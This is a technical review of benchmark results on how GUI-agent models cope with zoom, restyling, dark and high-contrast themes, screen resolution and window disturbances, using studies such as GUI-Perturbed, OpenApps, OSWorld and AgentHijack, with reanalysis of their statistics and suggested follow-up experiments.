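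The reuse can greatly reduce the McNemar value. If all 12 results for a screen always changed together, the effective counts would be a twelfth as large, or 31.5 losses and 26.7 gains, and the value would be 0.25. The right figure lies between 0.25 and 4.65. If the changes on one screen have an average correlation of ρ, the pooled value shrinks by a factor of about 1 + 11ρ. A correlation of only 0.02 brings 4.65 below the threshold, and the actual correlation is very probably higher because the three models have a common ancestor. The zoom result stays above the threshold even with a twelfth of the counts, which lowers its pooled value from 81 to about 6.

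The results with direct instructions give a better reason to suspect some harm. Restyling lowered the hit rate by 2.2 points on average (1.3 for GTA1, 2.8 for Qwen2.5-VL, 2.4 for UI-TARS-1.5). The average drop with relational instructions was 0.3, but those instructions may have changed with the page. For direct instructions, the rounded percentages imply about 141 losses and 90 gains, which gives a McNemar value near 11. A correlation of about 0.36 would be needed to bring this value below the threshold. But anyone who picks a subgroup after seeing the results is likely to pick one where chance has exaggerated the effect.

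A loss of about 2 points is therefore a reasonable guess for a restyled page with a direct instruction, though the true loss could be zero. A bootstrap that resamples whole screens, keeping each screen's results together, would give an interval that accounts for the reuse of screens. Even then, we couldn't attribute the loss to the new style, because the same version also shuffled the elements.

For smaller text, the pooled McNemar value is only 2.2, which is not significant even if we ignore the reuse. The change in text size was mild, so we can't infer much from this result about text as small as 70% zoom makes it.

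### The much larger effect of the instruction

Changing the wording of the instruction lowered hit rates far more than any change to the page. On the original pages, hit rates were lower with relational instructions than with direct ones, by 27 points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5. Switching to relational instructions and zooming the page together lowered GTA1's hit rate by 35 points, 27 of which came from the instructions.

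Wang and colleagues see the drop as a failure of spatial reasoning, but results from a later benchmark, *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026), suggest that models have more trouble finding the elements. The benchmark pairs instructions that give different relations, such as "left of" and "right of", so that the correct target switches between two candidate elements. None of the 19 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, clicked correctly on more than 32% of the items. Depending on the model, 60% to 92% of predictions fell on neither candidate. When a click did land on a candidate, it was the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left/right and above/below, so the models mostly understood these relations.

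This matters for zoom as well. With a relational instruction the model needs to find a landmark and then a target that the instruction doesn't name, and zooming out shrinks both. It's no surprise that GTA1 and Qwen2.5-VL lost more points to zoom with relational instructions. (UI-TARS-1.5 lost slightly fewer, but it had only 35% to lose.)

### The case for memorised positions

Wang and colleagues argue that the models encode absolute positions at a fixed scale, so changing the zoom breaks the associations they have learned. Suppose a search button is usually at (1200, 300). If the page shrinks towards its top left corner, the button moves to (840, 210), about 370 pixels away. A model that had learned the old position would click on whatever is there now. Wang and colleagues saw models click on elements that had taken the target's former place. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation,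 but they don't say how many of the 485 lost hits were clicks of this kind.

The restyled pages in *GUI-Perturbed* count against the idea that the models relied heavily on remembered positions. Shuffling moves elements without shrinking them to 70%, and such reliance should have lowered the models' scores a good deal, but the net loss was 1.2 points. This objection is weaker if the targets moved only a short distance, as when a button swaps places with its neighbour. The border test in *MVP* has the same weakness. It moved every target without changing its size and caused no net loss, but the shift was only 28 pixels, which is tiny compared with 370.

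Work on how models produce coordinates offers some support. In *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model has to learn without explicit guidance which digits belong to which place in the image, and that what it learns fails at resolutions it never saw in training. They added marker tokens that work like the numbers along a ruler, which raised the score of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro from 31.1% to 37.2%. Their argument applies better to screen resolution than to browser zoom, because zooming in a browser window of fixed size changes neither the screenshot's dimensions nor the coordinates of each place in the image.

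### The case for smaller targets

At 70% zoom, a target has 49% of its area at 100% zoom (0.7 × 0.7). If the model's clicks still scatter by the same number of pixels, more of them will miss.

Suppose a model aims at the middle of a wide button 24 pixels high, and its vertical errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. It would miss when the error exceeds 12 pixels, which happens 0.3% of the time. At 70% zoom, half the button's height is only 8.4 pixels, so the same errors would cause a miss 3.6% of the time, lowering the hit rate by 3.3 points. With a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the drop would be 7.7 points. The measured drops ranged from 3.3 to 7.9 points.

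Real pages mix large and small targets, so these standard deviations don't measure the models' precision. But slight imprecision is enough to explain a drop of this size, even if the models haven't memorized positions. The scatter may also grow when the page shrinks, because each item fills less of a patch. Resizing added little to this loss of detail, because Wang and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 patches per image, more than a 4K screenshot needs.

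One objection is that models seldom miss by a few pixels. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong clicks of ten grounding models, including GTA1 and UI-TARS-1.5, on five sets of screenshots. About 74% to 88% of these clicks hit another interface element rather than empty background. The largest group landed on elements outside a rectangle three times the target's width and height. Different models also often chose the same wrong element, which suggests that they confuse similar-looking elements more than they aim imprecisely.

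The objection is about misses in general, so it leaves open what causes the *extra* misses at 70% zoom. In the example above, only 0.3% of clicks miss narrowly at full size. Even if nearly all of the model's errors on the original page were clicks on look-alikes, narrow misses could still account for all of the extra misses. Smaller targets may also lead the model to confuse elements more often, since fine print and small icons distinguish similar buttons.

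Tests with enlarged screenshots suggest that size itself affects accuracy. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) describes a system that selects a 1,000-pixel region of the screen and magnifies it before a second model picks the exact point. With UI-TARS-72B as the second model, threefold magnification improved accuracy the most. Magnifying a region spreads the target over more patches without changing the region's contents or layout. It also changes the pixel coordinates, which should hurt a model that relies on absolute positions.

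If narrow misses are the cause, the hit rate may overstate the practical harm. *Right Click, Wrong Box* reports that, for every model tested, bounding-box scoring rejects some clicks that would work. Some of the narrow misses on a zoomed page may be such clicks.

### More of the page in view

Zooming out can also bring more elements into view that an agent could confuse with the target, an effect neither explanation covers. At 70% zoom, a window of fixed size has room for about twice as much of the page as at 100% (1 ÷ 0.49 = 2.04).

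In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra content by placing one or three unrelated screenshots beside the original, which stayed the same size. Accuracy fell for most models. Adding one screenshot doubles the content, much as 70% zoom can. But the target also moved to a random cell of a larger image, so its position may have contributed to the drop.

Liu and colleagues also cropped screenshots around the target. The right crop corrected 24.1% of the clicks that had missed on the full screen and caused misses in only 1.3% of those that had hit. Cropping both makes the target a larger part of the image and removes surrounding clutter, so either change could explain the improvement. Targets that already filled more than 2% of the full screen generally did worse after cropping. Cropping helped small targets, which zooming out makes an even smaller part of the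 image.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Four altered screenshots of each page would separate the three causes. In the first three, blank space fills whatever the page leaves uncovered.

| Screenshot | If positions are memorised | If smaller targets are the cause | If extra content is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page at 70%, in the top left corner | Hit rate drops | Hit rate drops | No drop |
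| Page at 70%, placed so that the target's centre stays where it was | No drop | Hit rate drops | No drop |
| Page at full size, shifted so that the target's centre moves as far as in the first screenshot | Hit rate drops | No drop | No drop |
| Page at full size on a larger canvas, with more web content to the right and below | No drop | No drop | Hit rate drops |

The second and third screenshots are decisive for the claim about memory because each changes the target's size or its position, but not both. With drops of around 5 points, testing a single model on 390 pages would often give an unclear result, so the experiment would need more pages than *GUI-Perturbed* has.

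The clicks that Wang and colleagues already collected could also help narrow down the cause. If smaller targets are the cause, many of the 485 lost hits should be clicks just outside the target. If changed positions are the cause, many should be close to the target's old coordinates. Clicks on similar elements elsewhere would suggest confusion, which smaller details or extra content could cause. In one example they published, UI-TARS-1.5 was told to click the "View Deal" button for a particular flight, but at 70% zoom it clicked a "View Deal" button in an advertisement. That fits confusion between similar elements better than a narrow miss.

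Current evidence favours smaller targets, perhaps along with extra content, over memorised positions as the explanation for the drop. The change in target size alone can account for how large the drop is, magnification helps, and moving elements around did little net harm. The evidence for memorised positions is mainly a type of click that nobody has counted.

Which explanation is right also matters for newer models. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where many targets are tiny, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 27.6% and GTA1-7B 50.1%, while Liu and colleagues measured 70.1% for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. If small targets cause the zoom loss, Qwen3.5-27B should lose less than the two 7B models at 70% zoom. Icons would still be a weak point, since it hit only 50.2% of them on that benchmark, compared with 82.4% of the text targets.

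## Dark, black-and-white and unusual-font themes: the OpenApps tests

A change of theme can leave every element in place, unlike browser zoom. Ullrich and colleagues used OpenApps to test a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a font that imitates handwriting. The dark theme cut the success rate of one agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from 41% to 5%. But in a second experiment with the same agent, the collapse appeared at only one of three screen resolutions. The black-and-white theme and the font did not clearly harm any agent.

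### Six apps in eight versions

Meta's researchers released OpenApps in November 2025, and Ullrich and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. OpenApps consists of six browser apps: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a code editor and a shop. Each app reads its colours, fonts and contents from settings files, so an experimenter can restyle it without changing its code.

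The 15 tasks are deliberately simple, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list, deleting an event from the calendar or saving a town on the map. Ullrich and colleagues kept them short, hoping to see the effect of the interface without the many other things that go wrong in long tasks.

They ran the tasks in eight versions of the apps. Four differ in appearance:

- the default light theme
- a dark theme
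- a black-and-white theme
- Brush Script MT, a font that looks like brush lettering

The other four versions keep the default look and change the text. One is in German, one has long descriptions, one has misleading descriptions, and one has adversarial text, such as a banner announcing that the task is already complete. Each version applies to all six apps at once.

OpenApps scores a run by comparing the apps' stored data with the data that the finished task should leave behind. Everything has to match, so an agent that adds the milk but also deletes another item fails.

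Ullrich and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials with seven agents and reported results by theme for six models. UI-TARS, the only one of the six that does not use the accessibility tree, is the most vulnerable to colour changes.

### Success by theme

The first four columns of figures are average success rates over the 15 tasks. The last two are estimates of how far apart the default and dark scores could be by chance.

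| Agent | Default | Dark | Black and white | Script font | Change in dark theme, in points | Margin with 3 runs per task | Margin with 8 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 82% | 84% | +3 | ±12 | ±6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% | 77% | 76% | −6 | ±17 | ±9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% | 42% | 43% | −36 | ±13 | ±7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21% | 12% | 29% | 23% | −9 | ±12 | ±6 |
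| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 5% | 3% | −3 | ±11 | ±6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% | −1 | ±5 | ±3 |

The margins come from a measure of spread that Ullrich and colleagues report for each theme, the mean absolute deviation. If a share p of the runs on a task succeed, and each run counts as 0 or 1, this deviation is 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice the variance. Call its average over the tasks M. With n runs on each of 15 tasks, the 95% margin for the difference between two themes is then

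1.96 × √((M₁ + M₂) ÷ (30 × (n − 1)))

For UI-TARS, M is 0.18 in the default theme and 0.07 in the dark theme. With three runs per task, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 60) = 0.13, or 13 points.

The right value of n is uncertain. Ullrich and colleagues mention three random seeds per task, but some of their success rates for single tasks are 12.5% or 14.3%, which take at least eight and seven runs respectively. 10,000 trials spread evenly over seven agents, eight versions and 15 tasks would give about 12 for each combination. However, the averages by theme use one fixed wording of each task and may rest on fewer runs than the project as a whole. Three is a cautious guess for n, and eight is a more likely one.

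UI-TARS's fall in the dark theme is far outside either margin. Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 69% to 77% and GPT-4o from 78% to 84%, differences that chance could produce even with eight runs. These figures are therefore not evidence that GPT-4o reads Brush Script better than an ordinary font.

The result for Kimi-VL is less clear. Its 9-point drop in the dark theme is within the margin for three runs but outside the margin for eight. The 17-point gap between its dark and black-and-white scores exceeds both margins, but it is the gap between the best and worst of four themes, and with 36 pairs of themes in the table to choose from, a gap this large could arise by chance. Across the five agents that had an accessibility tree, scores fell by an average of about 3 points in the dark theme. That is close to the limit of what chance could explain, so dark themes may lower scores slightly in general.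 The tests can't really settle whether the theme affects Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA, because both fail over 90% of the time even in the default theme.

These margins cover only repeats of the same 15 tasks. That is a small number, and other tasks could give different results. The UI-TARS result does at least involve several tasks. In the default theme, the agent always opened the right page when asked to. It removed a saved place in 93% of runs, emptied the shopping cart in 91%, added a to-do item in 80%, ticked one off in 71% and put a product in the cart in 56%. An average of 5% over 15 tasks means that at most one of these six could have kept its default score. Removing a saved place fell from 93% to zero, although the agent managed it every time in the black-and-white theme and with the script font.

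### The fonts

The OpenApps tests included Brush Script as a deliberately difficult font, and people would find a calendar in it tiresome to use. Switching to it didn't change any agent's score by more than chance could explain. UI-TARS, which had to read the text from screenshots, scored 43% with Brush Script and 41% without it.

Ullrich and colleagues also tested common web designs on a few tasks that involved adding items to the to-do list. They used three popular fonts, three popular colour palettes, three more languages and the default. UI-TARS succeeded in every run under nine of these ten settings, but in only a third of runs with the font Roboto.

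Roboto is a plain, widely used typeface, so an agent that copes with Brush Script should be able to read it. If each setting had three runs, only two of the 30 runs failed, and two random failures would fall under the same setting about 7% of the time. That is somewhat unlikely, but coincidence still seems more likely than a special difficulty with Roboto.

### A collapse at one resolution

Ullrich and colleagues then ran UI-TARS in the four appearance versions at three screen resolutions.

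| Screen resolution | Default | Dark | Black and white | Script font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 | 69% | 6% | 64% | 76% |
| 1280×720 | 63% | 61% | 52% | 70% |
| 480×320 | 48% | 47% | 42% | 42% |

The dark theme lowered performance by 63 points at 1920×1080, 2 points at 1280×720 and 1 point at 480×320. Chance can't explain this pattern. The losses at the two higher resolutions differ by 61 points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 17 points even with only 27 runs behind each figure.

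In the other three versions, the agent gained 6 to 12 points when the screen resolution increased from 1280×720 to 1920×1080. A developer who chose the higher resolution based on the light theme results would have picked the one setting at which the agent almost never succeeds with the dark theme.

In the default version, UI-TARS scored 41% in the main test but between 48% and 69% in this experiment, and Ullrich and colleagues don't explain the difference. Leaving out hopeless tasks, as they do elsewhere, would not fully account for it. UI-TARS scored zero in the default version on only four of the 15 tasks, so dropping those would raise 41% to 56% at most. Perhaps this experiment used an easier selection of tasks.

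The main test's four scores (41%, 5%, 42% and 43%) have roughly the same proportions as those in one row, 1920×1080, with a collapse only in the dark theme. The main test therefore probably ran at or near that resolution. If it had run at 1280×720, OpenApps might have shown no effect of dark themes on UI-TARS.

### Why low contrast cannot be the whole explanation

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme may have had lower contrast. Designers measure contrast as a ratio,

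(L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white gives 21:1. The ratio depends on the two colours and on nothing else. The dark theme used the same colours at all three resolutions, so its contrast was the same at 1280×720, where the agent did nearly as well as in the light theme, as at 1920×1080, where it failed. Something that differs between the two screens has to be part of the cause.

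Dark themes also don't need to have low contrast. Material Design's *Dark theme*, part of Google's guidance for app designers, sets a minimum contrast of 15.8:1 between white body text and the dark surface behind it. Light themes can have faint parts too. In a sample settings file that Ullrich and colleagues print for the calendar, which has a white background, the contrast works out at 15.4:1 for text but only 3.4:1 for the blue of buttons and links. According to the OpenApps documentation, Facebook Research's *Building Blocks for Digital Agents Research*, each app has its own dark-theme settings, so anyone could calculate the ratios for the dark versions in the same way.

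Contrast could still matter in combination with image size. When software shrinks a screenshot, thin letters and outlines blend with the background and become fainter. With a limit of 1,280 patches, for example, a 1920×1080 screenshot would shrink to 1316×728, while a 1280×720 screenshot takes 46 × 26 = 1,196 patches and would barely change. Text that was legible at full size in both themes might stay legible after shrinking in the light theme but not in the dark one. This would produce the observed pattern, though a fall from 69% to 6% seems too large for this effect alone. On the light pages in *GUI-Perturbed*, a 70% zoom, which shrinks elements by about as much, lowered UI-TARS's accuracy per click by only 5 or 6 points.

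The theme may also have a fault that appears only in wide windows. Web pages often have style rules that apply only above a certain width. If one of those rules put dark text on a dark menu, the menu would be unreadable at 1920×1080 but readable at 1280×720. The experiment would then have measured the effect of a badly made theme, and we could conclude little from it about dark themes in general.

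A broken batch of runs is a less likely explanation for the collapse, because it appeared more than once. Ullrich and colleagues ran a smaller test of combined changes, in which UI-TARS opened pages, added to-do items and added calendar events. It scored 0% in the dark theme and 11% in each of two combinations that included it. In the three settings without the dark theme, it scored 67%, 67% and 75%. Most of these scores are multiples of one-ninth, which suggests about nine runs per setting. That is too few for a precise estimate but enough to show a difference this large.

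Two changes to the experiment would narrow down the cause. The first is to raise the limit on image size, so that the model sees the 1920×1080 dark screens without any shrinking. If success recovers, the loss of faint detail was responsible. The second is to keep the limit and brighten the text and outlines in the dark theme. If neither helps, the wide layout itself needs a closer look. (The agent's behaviour offers some clues as well, since it repeated actions more often and wandered into irrelevant apps in the dark theme.)

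### Kimi-VL's range from 63% to 4%

Ullrich and colleagues report in their abstract that the average success of another agent, Kimi-VL, fluctuates from 63% to 4% across versions of the apps. Over all 15 tasks, its scores range from 29% in the black-and-white theme to 2% in German and with adversarial text.

The higher figures leave out every task on which the agent failed in all eight versions. About seven of the 15 tasks must remain, because 29% × 15 ÷ 7 is 62% and 2% × 15 ÷ 7 is 4%. Dropping the other eight more than doubles every difference in percentage points, and it makes a weak agent look like a capable one that fails when the theme changes. There is still a case for dropping them, since tasks the agent always fails can't show any harm from a theme. Ullrich and colleagues apply the rule to each agent separately, so the averages of two agents can refer to different tasks.

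Changed words, rather than appearance, account for 19 of the 27 points between the highest and lowest scores. The default version scores 21%, the black-and-white theme scores 8 points higher, and the German and adversarial versions score 19 points lower. The four appearance versions alone range from 12% to 29%, or about 26% to 62% on the seven remaining tasks.

The difference is clearest in the task of opening a named page. Kimi-VL succeeded in 93% of runs in the default version, in every run in the dark and black-and-white themes, and in 88% with the script font. It never succeeded in German, and it succeeded in 13% of runs with adversarial text. Unlike the dark theme, the German version requires the agent to match an English request to a label in another language, so it isn't an appearance change in the sense used here.

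Another main finding has the same problem of combining appearance and text changes. OpenApps reports that, for Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, success varied more than twice as much across versions as within a single version. But Qwen2.5-VL's success rate ranges only from 3% to 8% across the appearance versions, and reaches 23% with changed texts. The scores by theme are therefore a better guide than the combined figure to whether an agent can handle a redesign.

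### Dark themes in newer tests

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other agents in OpenApps are also well behind the current generation. Two newer experiments tested dark themes on Android phones.

Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, ran nine agents on 20 tasks in both the ordinary and dark themes. All nine worked from screenshots alone. Two used a strong general model, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1, to plan and the smaller UI-Venus-72B to find where to click.

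| Agent | Ordinary theme | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 35% | 35% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 25% | 30% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 15% | 15% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 15% | 10% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15% | 15% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-7B | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 10% |

The agents completed 35 of 180 tasks in both the ordinary theme and the dark one. The largest change for any agent was 10 points, or two of its 20 tasks. A collapse like UI-TARS's would have left about four successes instead of 35, so these agents, which had no accessibility tree to rely on, did not have the same weakness. A loss of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed, since each agent had only 20 tasks and most agents failed most of them.

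Gong and colleagues nevertheless describe the agents as highly brittle, because an agent rarely completed the same task in all five of their settings, which also included a tablet screen, Chinese instructions and reworded instructions. That standard is severe for agents with such low scores. An agent that succeeds a third of the time would often fail at least one of five attempts at a task even if nothing changed. The dark theme did not contribute to the average decline in their results, whereas the tablet screen lowered the average from 19% to 11%.

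*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 116 phone tasks. It paired each task with one of 24 kinds of disturbance and ran each pair once. The dark theme was one of several changes that shared 44 tasks, so only a handful of runs per model can have involved it.

Theme changes were among the most damaging changes for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, but the smaller GUI-Owl-1.5-8B did better in the dark theme than in the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the particular tasks and the model's ability on them. Both models had the same tasks, though, so the choice of tasks can't by itself explain why only one improved. With so few tasks, chance could explain both results.

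They also suggest that altered screens generally cause failures because elements move and agents keep tapping the elements' old positions. That makes sense for a rotated phone or a denser display, but a dark theme doesn't usually move anything. If GUI-Owl-1.5-32B really does perform worse with a dark theme, something else must be the cause.

There is even less evidence for stronger models. The published figures from DigiWorld and *Affora* can't show a small loss. Wu and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-5.5, but their changes to phone apps don't include a dark theme. A large loss in dark themes seems specific to UI-TARS in one set of apps at one screen size, but it is unknown whether the strongest current models lose a point or two.

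### High-contrast modes

Operating systems offer people with low vision high-contrast modes that override each application's own colours. An agent that fails in such a mode is useless to someone who depends on that mode, because they could not switch it off and still follow what the agent is doing.

No one appears to have published a test of GUI agents in these modes. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people use computers, lists high-contrast settings among the aids they rely on, but its agent tests cover keyboard-only control and a magnified view of the screen. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which evaluates agents for blind users of desktop applications, recruited people who mainly use screen readers and included no users of high-contrast settings.

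The closest evidence, the black-and-white theme in OpenApps, is mildly reassuring. Five of the six agents scored 1 to 8 points higher in it than in the default theme, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 3 points lower. But in the experiment with three resolutions, UI-TARS scored 5 to 11 points lower in black and white at all three resolutions. With run counts like those in the main test, neither result would be distinguishable from chance. The results rule out a loss in this theme as large as the one UI-TARS had in the dark theme, but not a loss of 5 points.

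Two differences limit how far this applies to system-wide high-contrast modes. The black-and-white theme is part of the apps' own design, so the designers chose its colours to go together. A system-wide mode applies its palette to applications whose designers may never have checked the result, which can make icons or selected items hard to see. Many high-contrast palettes also put light text on a black background. Such a palette should help UI-TARS if it failed because its dark screens were faint, but the failure could return if the cause was the darkness itself. A useful test would therefore include one high-contrast palette with a light background and one with a dark background, at more than one screen resolution.

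## Screen resolution and window size on the desktop: OSWorld and AgentHijack

In OpenApps, UI-TARS failed in the dark theme at one screen resolution but not at two others. Researchers have also varied resolution and window size on desktops with ordinary software. In a 2024 test on 28 tasks, GPT-4V completed less than half as many when the application's window was moved, shrunk or hidden behind other windows. In a 2026 test, halving the width and height of the screenshots cut the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 24% to 12%, but much of that loss may come from click coordinates in the wrong units.

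### Moved, shrunken and covered windows

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop with real programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Each task starts from a prepared state in a virtual machine, and a script checks the files or settings that the agent leaves behind. The best agent completed 12% of the tasks, compared with 72% for computer science students who were new to the software.

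The window tests used GPT-4V with a method called Set-of-Marks. A program draws a numbered box around each element in the accessibility tree, and the model refers to an element by its number instead of giving coordinates. The model also gets the elements' names and text.

Xie and colleagues chose 28 tasks on which agents did fairly well, with a success rate of 50.79%. At the start of each task, they moved the application's window, shrank it to its minimum size, or opened irrelevant programs and maximised them to clutter the screen. The success rate fell by between 60% and 80%. These must be relative drops, because a rate of 50.79% can't fall by 60 percentage points, so the rate after the changes was roughly 10% to 20%.

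The agent only picked numbers and the program supplied the coordinates, so remembered screen positions are an unlikely cause, and the model can't have made a coordinate-conversion error. Poor planning is a better explanation. A window at its minimum size hides many of its controls, and a person would enlarge it. The agent could switch between windows to some extent, but it failed to maximise the one it needed and got stuck on other things.

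The true loss is probably smaller than 60% to 80%. If the tasks were chosen for good results in earlier runs, some of those results were luck and would not have recurred even with the windows untouched. A second run on the unchanged desktop would have shown how much of the drop came from this selection.

### Smaller screenshots in OSWorld

Xie and colleagues also shrank the screenshots to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their original width and height. The smallest measured 384×216 pixels. They ran these tests on a tenth of the tasks, or about 37.

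When GPT-4V worked from screenshots alone, it did better with larger images. But it had to give coordinates for the full 1920×1080 screen whatever the image size, so shrinking the image both removed detail and required the model to convert coordinates. For example, a button at (240, 128) in the smallest image needed a click at (1200, 640). With Set-of-Marks, which needs no conversion, the agent improved at 768×432 and got noticeably worse at 384×216.

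Neither pattern is strong evidence. Over all 369 tasks, GPT-4V succeeded on 5% from screenshots alone and on 12% with Set-of-Marks. At those rates, it would succeed on about two and four of 37 tasks, respectively, so one chance success could change the shape of the curve.

These tests are now dated. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the top agent at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5, without an accessibility tree, at 86.0%. Researchers have also built a harder successor, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. We can't infer from GPT-4V's trouble with a small window whether these newer agents would enlarge it.

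### How AgentHijack changes the resolution

*AgentHijack*, which Jingwei Sun and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, applies each of nine disturbances to 369 OSWorld tasks, for a total of 3,321 cases.

Its resolution change affects only the screenshot. The program captures the screen at 1920×1080 and shrinks the image to 960×540 before the agent receives it. The virtual machine keeps running at 1920×1080, so windows don't reflow and every element stays where it was. A menu item 24 pixels high on the screen is 12 pixels high in the image.

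Actually switching the display to 960×540, with scaling unchanged, would keep the menu item at 24 pixels and fit much less on the screen. The test is more like a model's interface shrinking a large screenshot than someone changing monitors.

The prompts don't tell the agent the size of the screen or of the image. The published procedure shrinks the screenshot but includes no step for scaling the agent's clicks back up. If no other part of the program does this, nearly all clicks miss, even when the agent picks the right point in the image, because the coordinates refer to the shrunken image rather than the screen.

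### Results for each agent

The table gives success rates on the clean desktop and under three disturbances. For the overlapping-windows test, the program opens another application, by default the code editor VS Code, before the agent starts. The locked screen, labeled "verification" in the benchmark, helps interpret the resolution results.

| Agent | Clean | Half-size screenshot | Overlapping windows | Locked screen |
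|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 4.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.2% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 14.3% | 18.9% | 9.4% |
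| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 19.3% | 10.5% |
| AgentHijack-Agent | 27.8% | 12.5% | 21.2% | 20.2% |

The first six agents are general-purpose models, and their scores on the clean desktop were already too low to fall much. In the original OSWorld set, 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible, and the right response is to report failure. An agent that gave up on every task would score 8.1%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the clean desktop and higher than four of the other five models. GPT-4o's drop with half-size screenshots amounts to two tasks.

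Claude 3.7 Sonnet's clean score may already include an error in converting coordinates between image sizes. Anthropic's interface shrinks a 1920×1080 image for standard-tier models, and the prompt for coordinates doesn't include any size. The half-size screenshot is small enough to avoid that shrinking, so the conversion problem may have differed between conditions.

The three UI-TARS models are a better test. They lost 6, 8 and 13 points with half-size screenshots, but only 2, 3 and 5 with an extra program open. With the extra program, they lost 15% to 20% of their successes, a far smaller share than GPT-4V lost in OSWorld's window tests. Gemini, by contrast, lost 5 points with the extra program and 1 with the smaller screenshots.

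Sun and colleagues also compared three image sizes: 1440×810, 960×540 and 480×270. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and AgentHijack-Agent both did worse with each reduction in size. AgentHijack-Agent combines a version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, trained further on disturbed screens, with a second agent that watches for problems. It scored higher than UI-TARS-1.5-7B at every size, but its lead at 960×540 was only 0.8 points, compared with 3.6 on the clean desktop.

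### Lost detail or wrong units?

The locked-screen test gives a rough idea of what UI-TARS scores when it can do almost nothing. The program locks the screen before the task, and the prompt for UI-TARS doesn't contain the password. UI-TARS-1.5-7B still scored 10.5%, perhaps largely on the impossible tasks. Half-size screenshots lowered its score to 11.7%, a drop about 90% as large as the one from locking the screen. The half-size drop was 78% as large as the locked-screen drop for UI-TARS-7B-DPO and 62% as large for UI-TARS-72B-DPO.

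One would expect this if nearly all clicks missed. Without conversion, a click on a half-size screenshot lands halfway between the target and the top left corner of the screen. It would hit a 24-pixel-high menu item only if the item's centre were within 24 pixels of the top edge, and even then it might miss horizontally. The agent could still complete tasks that it can do with the keyboard, which could account for the remaining successes.

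Lost detail could also greatly lower the chance of completing a whole task. In *GUI-Perturbed*, UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 91% of directly named targets on full-size pages. If halving the image lowered that to 80%, the chance of five hits in a row would fall from 62% to 33%. AgentHijack also limited agents to 10 or 15 steps (the paper gives both numbers), which left them little room to recover from misses.

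The gradual decline across the three image sizes supports this explanation. If the click coordinates were not being converted, most of the decline should appear at 1440×810, where every click would already fall short by a quarter of the target's distance from the corner. A published example also shows AgentHijack-Agent clicking accurately with a reduced screenshot, which would be hard with unconverted coordinates unless training had taught the model to enlarge them.

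The success rates don't show how much each cause contributed, but the recorded clicks should. If the clicks tend to land halfway from the target to the top left corner, the units are wrong, and doubling both coordinates would fix them. Until someone checks, the 12-point drop is weak evidence that UI-TARS can't read a smaller image.

### Resolution compared with the other disturbances

The next table shows the average drop in success rate, in percentage points, for all nine existing agents and for the three UI-TARS models alone. It excludes AgentHijack-Agent because its training included some of the disturbances.

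| Disturbance | How the program creates it | Nine agents | Three UI-TARS models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked screen | Locks the desktop before the task | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Resolution change | Halves the screenshot's width and height | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Pop-up | Draws a large message on the screenshot | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Minimised application | Minimises every window at step 3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Accidental touch | Clicks a random button at step 3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
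| Overlapping windows | Opens another application | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Network error | Blocks outside connections | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Marks | Draws 50 red stars on the screenshot | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Subtitle | Writes a line of text near the bottom edge | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Resolution change is among the three most harmful disturbances in both columns. For UI-TARS, it was more than twice as harmful as an extra application, though the possible unit error makes the ranking uncertain.

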